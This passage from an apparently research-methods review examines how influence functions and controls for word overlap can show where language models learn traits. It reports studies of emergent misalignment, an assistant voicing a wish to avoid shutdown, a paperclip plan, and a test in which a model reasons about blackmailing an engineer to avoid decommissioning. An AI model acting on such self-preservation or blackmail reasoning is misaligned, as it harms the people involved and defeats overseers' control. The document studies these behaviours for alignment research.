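These failures don't show that the model learned the facts from the distractors. With 50 documents per fact, plain gradient products found only 1 percent of the right documents for one model trained with distractors. The researchers then made two changes to the score and left the model as it was. They averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document, which raised the figure to 30 percent. They also replaced the usual loss for a token, $-\log p$, with the negative log-odds, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave the token. The two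 gradients are related by

$$\nabla_\theta\big(-\log p\big) = (1-p)\,\nabla_\theta\Big(-\log\tfrac{p}{1-p}\Big)$$

The log-odds loss removes the factor $1-p$ that causes the saturation described earlier. This change alone raised the figure to 35 percent, and both changes together raised it to 100 percent.

The log-odds loss also did better in a retraining test on the Wikipedia facts that Akyürek and colleagues used. Removing the documents that TRAK ranked highest lowered the model's accuracy by 40 percent with the log-odds loss, compared with 8 percent with the original. An estimator that fails a distractor test may therefore be poor at identifying what the model learned from.

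In the sorting task, the usual loss gave the highest scores to the names of irrelevant items, while the log-odds loss favoured words that matched the answer. The log-odds scores were more accurate and relied more on shared words, so a control for overlap shouldn't treat every shared word as a false match.

### BM25 as a baseline

Comparing an influence ranking with a BM25 ranking of the same documents shows how far shared words could explain the influence ranking. Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, ranked 100,000 documents both ways for 100 prompts and six models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. For OLMo2-1B, the top 100 documents from EK-FAC, an influence method, had 11 percent in common with the top 100 from BM25, while two unrelated rankings would share about 0.1 percent.

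With plain gradient products, the shared portion was only 1 percent. This could reflect noise rather than more abstract influence, because plain gradient products are the cruder estimate and random scores would agree with BM25 even less. A low figure is evidence of abstract influence only if the ranking is reliable, which researchers can check by repeating it with a second estimator or a retrained model.

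High agreement is also ambiguous because documents on the same subject tend to use the same words. Conversely, agreement can be low even when the two methods find documents that resemble the query in much the same way. In one example from a dataset of facts, Schoenegger and Roth found that BM25 and gradient similarity agreed on only one of five neighbours, though most of the documents on both lists had the same kind of answer as the query.

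The figures from Anders and colleagues also depend on how they defined the score. They ranked documents by the size of the influence, apparently regardless of its sign, and seem to have counted the prompt's words as well as the response's. The agreement could be different for responses alone.

### Minimal pairs and the contrast score

A minimal pair is two texts that differ only in the property under study, such as "The boy hurt himself" and the ungrammatical "The boy hurt herself". Sindlinger and colleagues score a training sentence $z$ by how much more it supports the correct member of the pair, $s^+$, than the incorrect one, $s^-$:

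$$\Delta\mathcal{I}(z) = \mathcal{I}(z, s^+) - \mathcal{I}(z, s^-)$$

For an ordinary influence function, this contrast score is the influence of $z$ on the log ratio of the two probabilities. The model reads from left to right, so it gives "The boy hurt" the same probability in both sentences, and that probability cancels in the ratio. A training sentence such as "The boy hurt the dog" should therefore have a contrast score near zero, even though it shares three words with the pair.

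The effect of the word that differs doesn't cancel. "He built the shed himself" could have a high contrast just because it makes "himself" more likely everywhere, without teaching the model that the pronoun must agree with its subject. A second pair would help separate these effects, with "The girl hurt herself" as the correct sentence and "The girl hurt himself" as the incorrect one. Making "himself" more likely everywhere raises the contrast for the boy and lowers it for the girl, so adding the two contrasts cancels that effect, while a document that teaches agreement still raises the total.

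Pairs are harder to construct for traits. Two replies that differ in attitude usually differ in many words, so much less of the overlap cancels.

### Removing a property from the corpus

Sindlinger and colleagues combined the contrast score with retraining. They split the corpus into sentences with and without a certain property, then trained one model on the whole corpus and another, from the same initial weights, on only the sentences without the property. If the first model prefers the correct member of a pair and the second doesn't, the removed sentences presumably caused the preference. Finally, they checked whether influence scores for those pairs ranked the removed sentences at the top.

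They used GPT-2 architectures with 125 million and 356 million parameters, trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed English text. Each search covered a sample of 5 million sentences. The four grammatical properties were:

- Existential "there" with a quantifier: "There are few cars" is correct and "There are all cars" is not.
- Negative polarity items, words like "anymore" that normally need a negation or a question: "I'm not playing anymore" is correct and "I'm playing anymore" is not.
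- Wh-islands, in which a question word must stay next to its noun: "Which girls ran?" is correct and "Which ran girls?" is not.
- Reflexives, such as "himself" in the pair about the boy.

The table gives results for the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens. Precision is the share of the ten sentences with the highest contrast under K-FAC that have the property. It covers only pairs that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. The last column shows how many of the top-ten sentences with the property contain the same critical word as the query, rather than another word of the same type.

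| Property | Accuracy, full corpus | Accuracy, property removed | Precision in the top 10 | Finds with the query's own word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential "there" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 85.5% | 88.5% |
| Negative polarity items | 86.0% | 54.0% | 50.9% | 79.0% |
| Wh-islands | 58.7% | 44.5% | 50.4% | 98.7% |
| Reflexives | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30.3% | 96.3% |

K-FAC did better than TrackStar and gradient similarity on all four properties, and its precision was high enough to show that the scores detect something relevant. The last column is less encouraging for abstract influence, because even when K-FAC found a sentence with the right property, the sentence nearly always repeated the query's own word. For a query with "himself", K-FAC mostly found other sentences with "himself", and seldom sentences with "themselves". This is partly because the contrast score focuses on the word that differs.

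BM25 reached 100 percent on reflexives, compared with K-FAC's 30 percent, but its perfect score follows from the experiment's design. The researchers selected the sentences to remove by searching for reflexive pronouns, after a more sophisticated filter missed too many, so any sentence containing "himself" counted as a correct find. BM25's contrast for this pair depends only on "himself" and "herself".

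BM25 also matched the best influence method on wh-islands. This is odd because "Which girls ran?" and "Which ran girls?" contain the same words, so BM25 should give every document a contrast of zero. Its result may reflect how the software ordered ties. BM25 did worse than the best influence method on the other two properties and on facts.

The labels are also imperfect. Sindlinger and colleagues checked the wh-island filter by hand on 100 sentences. Only 62 percent of the sentences it selected had the construction, and it found 62 percent of all the sentences that had it. The results also depend on which pairs are included. When the researchers adjusted the models' probabilities for sentence length, precision rose from 30.3 to 46.2 percent for reflexives and fell from 50.9 to 27.5 percent for negative polarity items, where only eight pairs remained.

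### Facts about named things

For facts, the researchers used relations between two named things, such as a city and its country. A model had to pick the right answer from 5 to 60 candidates under three phrasings. They considered only facts whose two names appeared together in at least ten training sentences. For each such fact the full model knew, they removed every sentence containing both names. They also removed sentences containing only one of the names, unless that name appeared in 30,000 or more sentences.

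Removal had little effect. For a model trained on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia, accuracy fell from 20.5 to 17.3 percent. The full model got 261 facts right that the filtered model got wrong, while the reverse was true for 158. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that removal sometimes helps by eliminating a competing answer. For example, a model trained without "Warsaw" may be more likely to choose Prague as the Czech capital. But the two models also read their training data in different orders, and the researchers trained only one pair of models per setting, so many of the 261 differences may be due to chance. This is less of a worry for grammar, where the corresponding numbers were 69 and 1 for existential "there", 33 and 1 for negative polarity items, and 354 and 103 for reflexives.

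No influence method had more than 35 percent precision on facts with the openly licensed text, or more than 26 percent with Wikipedia. Among K-FAC's top ten sentences for the Wikipedia model, 66 percent named only one of the two things in the fact and 19 percent named both. Depending on the setting, another 4 to 9 percent expressed the relation with a different answer, and 2 to 13 percent expressed it without naming either thing.

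The precision figures may be too low. A sentence counted as a correct find only if it contained both names, but sentences with only one name may well help a model guess. The researchers had also removed many of those, and losing them could be part of the reason the filtered model failed.

It is less clear how much models learn from partial matches in general, and Sindlinger and colleagues cite conflicting results on grammar. Misra and Mahowald (2024) removed phrases like "a beautiful five days" from a corpus, and their models still learned the construction from related ones. Oba and colleagues (2024) inserted invented words, and their models learned the words' grammar from direct examples but not indirect ones.

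### Short texts and normalised gradients

About 22 percent of the top sentences for facts had no finite verb, and most of these were fragments that mentioned a correct name, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to rescaling every gradient to the same length.

A simplified calculation shows why short texts benefit. Suppose each token contributes a gradient of length 1 in its own direction. A text of $n$ tokens then has a gradient of length $\sqrt{n}$, and if $m$ of its tokens match the query, the rescaled score is proportional to $m/\sqrt{n}$. A four-token fragment with one match scores 0.5. A sentence that states the fact and matches both names scores only 0.4 if it has 25 tokens, about the average for the Wikipedia corpus.

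Leaving gradients unscaled would favour long documents instead. Comparing texts of similar length, or reporting scores with and without scaling, would show whether length affects the result.

### What removal leaves open

The split-corpus design provides evidence that influence scores alone can't, because it tests a second model trained without the removed sentences. But removing a property by searching for words also removes those words. A model that was never trained on "himself" or "herself" will do badly on the pair about the boy, whether or not it has learned agreement abstractly. The same problem made one common set of tests for negative polarity items unusable. The incorrect sentences in those tests contained "ever", and the filtered models scored better than the full ones, presumably because the word was missing from their training data and they therefore assigned it a low probability.

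A removal test for abstract influence would have to remove documents that share the theme but few of the words, then compare the effect with that of removing the same number of unrelated documents with the same word overlap. It would also need several training runs, since chance differences between models can be large. The experiments by Sindlinger and colleagues used small models and one random seed, so they can't show whether scores depend less on words in larger models. The experiments also left out the embedding and output layers, where token matching is strongest.

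### Preselected candidates

Calculating a gradient for every document takes a lot of compute, so many studies first make a shortlist with a method that needs less. A shortlist based on TF-IDF or BM25 contains only documents that share words with the query. If all the top results share words with the query, the shortlist could be the reason.

A shortlist based on embeddings has the opposite bias. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization*, traced the outputs of fine-tuned models back to pretraining data, and computed influence only for the documents whose embeddings were nearest to the query's. They reasoned that documents with a similar meaning are more relevant and easier to interpret than those that only share words. That may be sensible for finding sources to show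 a user, but the search can't show that influence depends on meaning, because the top ten documents would still look related to the query even if someone shuffled the influence scores within the shortlist.

Anders and colleagues measured how many influential documents a BM25 shortlist would leave out. For OLMo2-1B, a shortlist of BM25's top 1,000 documents would have included only 28 percent of the 100 most influential ones. Even a shortlist of 20,000 documents, a fifth of the collection, would have missed about a third.

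Anders and colleagues nevertheless recommend using BM25 for the shortlist and influence to refine it. Their main support is a test in which influence scores distinguished BM25's top 100 documents from random ones fairly well, with an area under the curve of 0.83 (guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1). This shows that documents BM25 ranks highly tend to have influence. But the area under the curve was only 0.63 when they tested whether BM25 finds the influential documents, and they say that word matching may miss a considerable portion of them.

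Scoring a random sample of documents from outside the shortlist gives only a rough idea of what the shortlist missed. Suppose a corpus has 10 million documents and none of 10,000 randomly chosen ones outscores the shortlist's tenth result. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, or 3,000 higher-scoring documents in the whole corpus. Scoring every document is the only way to be sure of the top ten.

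### Comparison at matched overlap

The most direct control is to compare related and unrelated documents that share equally many words with the query. In a made-up example, a researcher scores 200 documents for the shutdown query. Half are about someone or something that wants to go on living, and half are not. The related documents have a mean score of 0.042 and the unrelated ones 0.018, which looks like a clear effect of theme.

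| Words shared with the reply | Related documents | Mean score | Unrelated documents | Mean score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many | 80 | 0.050 | 20 | 0.050 | 0 |
| Few | 20 | 0.010 | 80 | 0.010 | 0 |
| All | 100 | 0.042 | 100 | 0.018 | 0.024 |

Once the researcher compares like with like, the theme makes no difference. Related documents score higher on average only because more of them share many words with the reply. In a second set of documents, the overall means are exactly the same, but the effect survives:

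| Words shared with the reply | Related documents | Mean score | Unrelated documents | Mean score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many | 80 | 0.046 | 20 | 0.034 | 0.012 |
| Few | 20 | 0.026 | 80 | 0.014 | 0.012 |
| All | 100 | 0.042 | 100 | 0.018 | 0.024 |

Here a related document scores 0.012 higher than an unrelated one with similar overlap. Half of the original difference remains, and shared words account for the other half. With more bands, the matched difference is

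$$\sum_b w_b\,\big(\bar{\mathcal{I}}_b^{\,\text{related}} - \bar{\mathcal{I}}_b^{\,\text{unrelated}}\big)$$

where $\bar{\mathcal{I}}_b$ is the mean score in band $b$ and $w_b$ is the share of the related documents in that band.

The result depends on how well overlap is measured. With just two bands, related documents could still share more words with the completion than unrelated ones within each band. Counting all words equally would also be inaccurate, because a match affects influence more when the model found the word hard to predict and when the words before it are similar. A better measure would use the model's own tokens, weight each by how improbable the model found it in the completion, and include short phrases. The documents should also be of similar length.

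The researcher has to draw documents from the whole ranking. Comparing only the top 100 would distort the result, because a document with few shared words can only get there if something else, whether theme or estimation error, raised its score. Whoever decides which documents are related should not see their scores.

Some bands may contain hardly any unrelated documents, since few texts repeat the words of a shutdown reply without being about survival. Researchers can write the missing documents, as Grosse and colleagues did when they edited sentences about Astrobia. The distractors described above come close to this design. But the documents stating the facts still shared a distinctive word with the query, so a method could pass the test by matching that word.

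Matching can also remove too much. If a model learned about survival partly from sentences containing "continue existing", matching on that phrase hides some of what it learned. A matched difference of zero means that a shared theme adds nothing beyond the shared words, but the model may still have learned more than the words.

### What a paper should report

Before claiming abstract influence, a paper should report at least:

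- how the researchers chose the documents to score, including any shortlist or filter, and how documents from outside the shortlist scored;
- which model wrote the completion, which of its tokens count towards the score, and how probable they were under the model being studied;
- the full top-ranked list for every query, together with BM25's ranking of the same documents and a check on how stable the influence ranking is;
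- the difference in scores between related and unrelated documents at matched overlap and similar length, with its uncertainty, using labels from people who didn't see the scores;
- the results for several paraphrases of the completion.

None of this requires retraining. However, a paper needs retraining to support a claim that the model would have behaved differently without the related documents. It should also report the results of removing those documents, compared with removing unrelated documents of equal overlap, over several training runs.

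## What each pattern would imply about how traits are learned

A study could pass all of these checks without settling how a model learns traits, because an influence score concerns a single reply, while a trait shows up across many. Whether the top documents share the reply's words or its theme, a claim about traits would take several more steps to support.

### Two arguments

The argument from shared words goes like this:

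1. The documents that most raise the probability of a reply share its words, and at equal overlap a shared theme adds nothing.
2. A document's influence score reflects what the model learned from it during training.
3. So the model learned this reply from texts that contain its words.
4. Other replies that show the trait in different words have their own word-matching documents.
5. The trait is therefore a collection of phrases, each tied to the contexts in which similar phrases appeared in training.

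The argument from shared themes starts from the opposite finding:

1. The documents that most raise the probability of a reply share its theme or attitude, and word overlap doesn't explain their scores.
2. A document's influence score reflects what the model learned from it during training.
3. Texts with few words in common raise the probability of the same reply by changing weights that respond to what they share.
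4. The model uses the same weights for other replies that show the trait.
5. The trait is therefore a general pattern that many differently worded texts support, and no single text is essential to it.

Step 4 of both arguments goes beyond the evidence by generalizing from one reply to the trait. Step 3 of the argument from shared themes is also weak. Two texts could raise the probability of a reply through entirely different weights, one because of its tone and the other because of its subject.

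### What the arguments predict

| Test | If a trait is phrases tied to contexts | If a trait is a general pattern |
|---|---|---|
| New wording | The trait appears only where the wording resembles training text | The trait appears about as often as before |
| New language | The trait is absent unless texts in that language show it | The trait appears if the model represents the relevant concepts in both languages |
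| Deleting documents that contain certain words | The trait disappears from replies with those words and survives elsewhere | The trait weakens slightly everywhere |
| Adding stories or descriptions | They help only if they contain the reply's phrases in similar contexts | They can change behaviour in situations they never mention |
| Larger models | The model knows more phrases, but transfer is no better | Transfer improves if larger models have more general concepts |

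Suppose a developer deletes every document containing "shut down" from a model's training data. If resistance to shutdown is learned as a set of phrases, the model should stop objecting to being "shut down" but might still object to being "switched off". If it is learned as a general pattern, stories about switching machines off would help preserve both objections. The test should let the model choose between actions described in other words, because a model that has never read a phrase will seldom produce it, however it learned the trait.

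Stories and descriptions are informative because they rarely look like an assistant's reply. An essay predicting that AI systems will resist shutdown describes how they behave, but it is written in the third person, so it contains few phrases a model could reuse in its own replies.

Each argument could also hold for a different model size. If the trend Grosse and colleagues reported is real, small models would learn traits tied to particular phrases, and large models would learn more general ones. The difference between a model's behavior on familiar wording and on new wording should then shrink as models grow, which researchers can check without computing influence scores.

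### Deleting sentences and adding stories

In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested deletion on grammar, which isn't a trait but shows up across many sentences. They trained five 67-million-parameter models on English Wikipedia and ranked the training sentences by their influence on 15 grammatical phenomena. One was the choice of pronoun in "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves". For each phenomenon, they excluded the sentences containing the construction and took the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5 percent of the corpus.

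Retraining without these influential sentences lowered accuracy on new test pairs by a median of about 12 percentage points more than removing random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. It also lowered accuracy more than removing the 60,000 sentences that BM25 ranked highest. The influential sentences had only about half the BM25 score of those top-ranked sentences, but they met a phenomenon's structural conditions, at least in part, at a median of 4.7 times the rate of the random ones.

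This fits the argument from shared themes, with sentence structure in place of theme. However, BM25 matched sentences against the whole vocabulary of the test pairs, most of which has no bearing on the grammar. Dai and colleagues had also set aside the sentences most likely to contain the deciding words, so the comparison puts word matching at a disadvantage. The comparison still suggests that model size isn't the only thing that makes influence look abstract, because these models are far smaller than the 810-million-parameter model whose top documents mostly matched phrases.

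Experiments that add texts to the training data bear more directly on the traits at issue. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on web text plus synthetic documents about AI systems, which made up about 1 percent of the total. The documents ranged from research papers to science fiction, and they showed AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations in one version and badly in the other. The researchers then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions and asked it to choose between them as an AI assistant.

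| Added documents | Misaligned choices, scenarios the documents resembled | Misaligned choices, held-out scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% |
| Badly behaved AI systems | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI systems | 9% | 6% |

Good behaviour carried over to scenarios that the generated documents didn't cover, as expected if the model had learned a general trait. Bad behaviour didn't, which looks more like narrow learning. But the web text already contained plenty about misbehaving machines, so adding more may have had little effect. The design also doesn't control for word overlap. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote all the scenarios, and a model could learn to prefer options with words like "oversight" if the well-behaved choices tend to contain them.

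Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report a comparison in *Teaching Claude Why* that is harder to explain by shared words. They placed Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas, including one in which it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted very similar temptations lowered the rate of misaligned behaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the responses also reasoned about ethics, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and 85 million tokens of such transcripts lowered it to about 1 percent. Just 3 million tokens of different conversations, in which a user faces a dilemma and the assistant gives advice, worked equally well.

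If the model had been learning phrases tied to contexts, the near-copies of the test should have worked best. In another experiment, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent when the researchers used fiction about well-behaved AI systems together with documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of the character it wants Claude to have. The stories were not about blackmail, and Kutasov and colleagues are unsure which of their features matter. The advice and the desired responses may also share the vocabulary of ethical reasoning. An experiment that changes a trait doesn't necessarily show how the model acquired it.

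### Imitation and planning

Grosse and colleagues draw a conclusion about the origin of traits from three replies in which an early version of Anthropic's assistant seemed to role-play as a misaligned AI. Two are the shutdown reply and the reply about becoming super intelligent. In the third, a user asks for a plan to make a large number of paperclips and suggests thinking like a "superintelligent goal-directed agent". The assistant proposes building an automated factory, defending it against attempts to stop production, and continuing until resources run out. The exchange resembles a well-known thought experiment about an AI that harms everyone else in pursuit of a trivial goal.

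For the 810-million-parameter model, the document shown for the paperclip reply just repeats the word "paper". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top documents for the paperclip and superintelligence replies are almost all articles on catastrophic risks from AI. Many of the documents for the paperclip reply discuss the thought experiment itself.

Grosse and colleagues consider a range of explanations, in which a model could stitch phrases together without regard to meaning, learn how certain characters tend to behave without understanding why, or simulate an agent in detail and plan how to achieve its goals. They reject stitching because they found no near-copies of the replies. If the model had planned the replies, they might expect influential documents about complex plans, but they found none. They conclude that the model was imitating characters in its training data and applying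 explicit descriptions of how such characters behave.

The researchers call their evidence against planning weak, because the influence behind a planning ability could be spread over so many documents that none ranks among the most influential. They then appeal to Occam's razor, arguing that imitation explains the replies, so there is no need to assume anything more sophisticated.

The curvature correction may make planning even harder to detect. It shrinks influence through weights that help the model predict many kinds of text, and the weights behind planning skills might be among them. It would have less effect on a rarer pattern, such as a machine saying that it enjoys living. AI stories could then fill the top of the list whether or not the model had planned its reply.

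The documents show that a little more weight on texts about dangerous AI would make these replies more likely in the pretrained model. This is good evidence about where the goals and attitudes could have come from, but not about how the model gets from a goal to a reply. A model might learn from novels that machines want to survive, then infer on its own what a machine with that aim should do.

Imitation and planning are also compatible, since a model can imitate a character who plans. The 2023 replies needed little planning, because one states a preference and another lists the steps of a familiar scenario. The blackmail test requires more planning. Kutasov and colleagues quote a model reasoning that decommissioning would prevent it from serving its goal, and that using an employee's affair as leverage would be the most effective response.

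Their explanation nevertheless resembles the one from 2023. They think the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and falls back on what it learned about AIs in pretraining. As evidence, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a sabotage test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, adds that a scaled-down version of the usual safety training barely reduced the behaviour in a smaller model, which suggests that the training failed to remove a tendency that was already there. This may explain why the model tended to protect itself, but not how it arrived at blackmail.

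### Objections to the premises

A single reply can represent a trait poorly. Sindlinger and colleagues cite work by Kowal and colleagues in which scores based on the loss for test examples favoured documents about generic concepts in the query over documents about the trait. The shutdown reply, for instance, is also about experiments, learning and consent.

The best solution is to average the scores over many replies that share the trait and little else. Suppose a document shares a phrase with one of 50 replies, scoring 0.5 for that reply and 0 for the others. Its average is 0.01, so it ranks below a document that scores 0.03 for every reply. Dai and colleagues averaged over at least 307 sentence pairs per phenomenon, which may be why their influential sentences depended so little on shared words. But averaging also favors documents that match anything else the replies have in common, such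 as a stock opening, so the replies should differ in format too.

A different objection is that word-matching documents can jointly teach a general pattern. Every flattering reply might have its own word-matching sources, but if all of those sources contain flattery, flattery may be easier for the model to learn than thousands of separate phrases. A defender of the argument from shared words can answer that, if the model had learned a general pattern, the sources of one flattering reply would also raise the probability of differently worded ones. This is a fair test, but it scores documents one at a time, and Sindlinger and colleagues note that the leave-one-out approach is prone to miss the effects of groups of documents. They also concede that a model may acquire a property by combining examples, in which case no set of removed documents fully isolates it.

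The argument from shared themes has the opposite problem, because thematic documents might teach only a style. Training on the scene with Hal, for instance, could teach a model to sound plaintive without affecting what it does when someone tries to turn it off.

The best way to tell whether training changed more than a model's tone is to measure its choices instead of its prose. Tice and colleagues counted which of two actions a model chose, and the blackmail test measures what a model does, so a change of tone alone shouldn't affect either result. Adding training documents changed both results. But those documents were generated for the purpose, and the stories that Kutasov and colleagues used also narrated the characters' reasons. Documents that happen to rank highly for a shutdown reply may have less effect.

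Finally, scores computed from the finished model may miss how a concept formed. Early in training, a model might learn from fairy tales what it means for a character to want to live, and only later apply this to machines. Science fiction could then score highly while the fairy tales score low. Grosse and colleagues attribute the method's failure to detect the formation of new circuits to their curvature approximation, which treats the model's outputs as changing linearly with its weights.

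This limitation may not matter to a developer who only wants to change the finished model, because they need to know what the model is sensitive to now. Tice and colleagues found that adding documents about well-behaved AI systems only in the last tenth of base-model training produced most of the benefit, so the behaviour was still easy to change at that point. This supports using influence scores as a guide to changing a trait, but to support either argument about how the model learned the trait, researchers would at least need scores from several points in training.

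### When a trait appears and what it is

On a mixed view, the abstract content of the training data determines which trait a model learns, and the wording determines when the model expresses it. The main evidence comes from models that misbehave on unrelated prompts after fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful answers. Even when 90 percent of the mix was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to general questions less than 0.4 percent of the time. The rate was 25.0 percent when a system prompt told the model to format its answers as Python strings, and 22.3 percent with the same prompt when only 20 percent of the mix was insecure code.

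The format determined when the model misbehaved, but the misbehaviour went well beyond writing insecure code. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that content shapes the trait itself. They trained models on synthetic documents about different specifications of how a model should behave, then gave every model the same alignment fine-tuning. The models could still end up with different values.

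"Wording" is too narrow a term for the cue, though. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes in which every fish dish contained poison and no other dish did. When 20 percent of the recipes were for fish, the model gave misaligned answers 8.7 percent of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3 percent of the time to one who wanted to make a quick buck in the maritime industry. It gave no misaligned answers when the same questions didn't mention the sea. Recipes seldom mention the maritime industry, so the cue here seems to be a topic.

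In other experiments, the cue was closer to wording alone. The training prompts included an instruction that presented the bad behaviour as acceptable. Similarly phrased instructions later triggered misbehaviour even when they meant the opposite.

Whether a cue matters seems to depend on the rest of the training data. Models fine-tuned on insecure code alone can misbehave without any cue. When the data also includes good examples, a cue that marks the bad ones lets a model fit both by learning when to misbehave. The same documents could teach a general trait or a conditional one, depending on what accompanies them. Neither argument accounts for this, because both are based on how individual documents resemble a reply, and that resemblance doesn't show which kind of trait the model learned.

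If the mixed view is right, adding the cue to the prompt while keeping the misaligned answer the same should move documents containing the cue up the influence ranking. Documents that share only the answer's attitude should move much less. Testing this requires access to the model's weights, which OpenAI has not released for GPT-4o. Dubiński and colleagues found the same effect of mixing in DeepSeek-V3.1, whose weights are public, but that model is far larger than any in the 2023 study.

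## Attribution experiments on traits

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure Python code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The experiments with insecure code and poisonous fish described above are variations on this experiment. Because researchers know which data produced the trait, they can check whether attribution scores identify the responsible examples and whether removing those examples weakens the trait.

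### Bad advice and unrelated harm

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that fine-tuning on wrong answers in any of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, caused broad misalignment, and more of it than insecure code did. GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions for each field, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. The subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than the obviously wrong ones.

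This is hard to explain if a trait is a set of phrases tied to contexts, because vulnerable code shares hardly any words with a reply that recommends violence. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) cites two other findings that count against shared words as the explanation. Harmless versions of the same datasets don't produce comparable misalignment, although they presumably use much of the same vocabulary. And insecure code didn't misalign models when the prompts said it was for educational purposes.

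Something other than shared words must connect the insecure code to the model's harmful phrases. This is true even if, as a defender of the phrase account could reply, the model learned those phrases in pretraining and fine-tuning only made it more likely to use them. Similarly, a common explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a harmful persona the model already had.

### Differences among harmful examples

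Paulo and colleagues tested whether some harmful examples matter more than others. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45 percent of its answers to a set of 44 test questions were misaligned. To compute influence on the trait, they sampled ten answers per question, had another model grade them, and used in outline this quantity as the query:

$$f(\theta)=\sum_q\sum_i \big(\bar r_q-r_{q,i}\big)\,\log p(y_{q,i}\mid x_q;\theta)$$

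Here $r_{q,i}$ is the grade of answer $y_{q,i}$ to question $x_q$, from 0 for misaligned to 9 for aligned, and $\bar r_q$ is the average grade for that question. If the average is 5, an answer graded 1 gets a weight of 4 and an answer graded 8 gets −3. Features common to all the answers, such as being in English or giving advice, largely cancel. This weighting serves the same purpose for a trait as the contrast score does for a minimal pair, but words that appear mainly in misaligned answers don't cancel.

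They then removed a fifth of the examples and retrained, with 12 training runs per condition. For comparison, they also ranked the examples with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text.

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Random | About 45% |
| Most influential | About 40% |
| Least influential | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | About 45% |
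| Least harmful according to WildGuard | About 47% |

The scores were informative throughout the ranking. Training on only the most influential tenth of the examples gave a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points higher than training on a random tenth, and training on the least influential tenth gave a rate about 20 points lower. Part of these differences may reflect how well each example teaches bad career advice. A model trained on the least influential fifth gave bad career advice slightly less than 80 percent of the time, compared with about 95 percent for a model trained on the full dataset.

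EK-FAC did only slightly better than gradient similarity. This fits the argument by Li, Zhao and colleagues that the curvature correction does little in LoRA-tuned models, but not their conclusion that influence functions mostly fail on language models. An example's length and loss predicted its effect poorly. Scores computed on one model worked less well for choosing another model's training data, so an example's influence depends partly on the model.

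### A concept direction in place of the loss

*Concept Influence* changes the query more radically. The method doesn't use the probability of a reply at all, but measures how strongly the reply activates a concept direction $v$ in one of the model's layers:

$$f_v(\theta)=v\cdot a_\ell(x;\theta)$$

Here $a_\ell(x;\theta)$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ when the model reads the test text $x$. In the influence formula, $f_v$ replaces the completion's log-probability, and the rest stays the same. The direction can come from a linear classifier or from a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many separate features that are mostly recognisable to a reader.

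A concept query removes one source of token overlap. Its error signal at layer $\ell$ is $v$ for every test text, whichever words come next. Layers above $\ell$ can't affect the activation, so they add nothing to the score, and the score no longer includes the output layer's matching of next words. Shared words can still raise the score through activation similarity in the lower layers.

The paper also derives some cheap alternatives. Dropping the curvature correction leaves a product of two gradients. The next step ignores how the model's weights link the query's activations to those of the training example $z$, which leaves

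$$-\,v\cdot\nabla_{a_\ell}\mathcal{L}(z,\theta)$$

This measures whether lowering the example's loss would push its own activations towards $v$. The test text has dropped out entirely, so this step is a drastic simplification. The projection difference replaces the gradient with a difference between two activations, one for the example's response $y$ and one for the response $y'$ that the model would have written itself:

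$$v\cdot\big[a_\ell(x,y)-a_\ell(x,y')\big]$$

The vector filter computes only $v\cdot a_\ell(x,y)$, leaving out the second activation. For 1,000 examples, the vector filter took 57 seconds and the projection difference took 142 seconds. Concept influence and ordinary influence functions each took nearly 20 minutes, not counting the time to estimate the curvature.

### Four half-misaligned datasets

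The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets, each half harmless and half misaligned. The misaligned halves contained bigoted or conspiratorial opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code, or wrong answers to school maths problems. In one maths problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, and the wrong answer gives 96 friends for May.

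A language model rated the fine-tuned models' replies for evil and for sycophancy. The researchers used persona vectors from earlier research, which are concept directions for such traits, to compute the influence of training examples on the five replies with the highest ratings. They then removed the examples with the highest or lowest influence scores and retrained.

Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced the trait, while training on only the top 10 to 20 percent could produce a more evil model than training on the whole dataset. Qwen's evil score was only about 1 out of 100 after training on the full insecure code dataset, and around ten times as high after training on the most influential examples. Llama showed no misalignment after training on insecure code.

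Concept influence did better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. For the evil trait, the projections were also competitive on the opinions and medical advice datasets, which resemble the test questions. But on the maths dataset, the vector filter sometimes found none of the harmful examples, and the projection difference was less reliable than ordinary influence.

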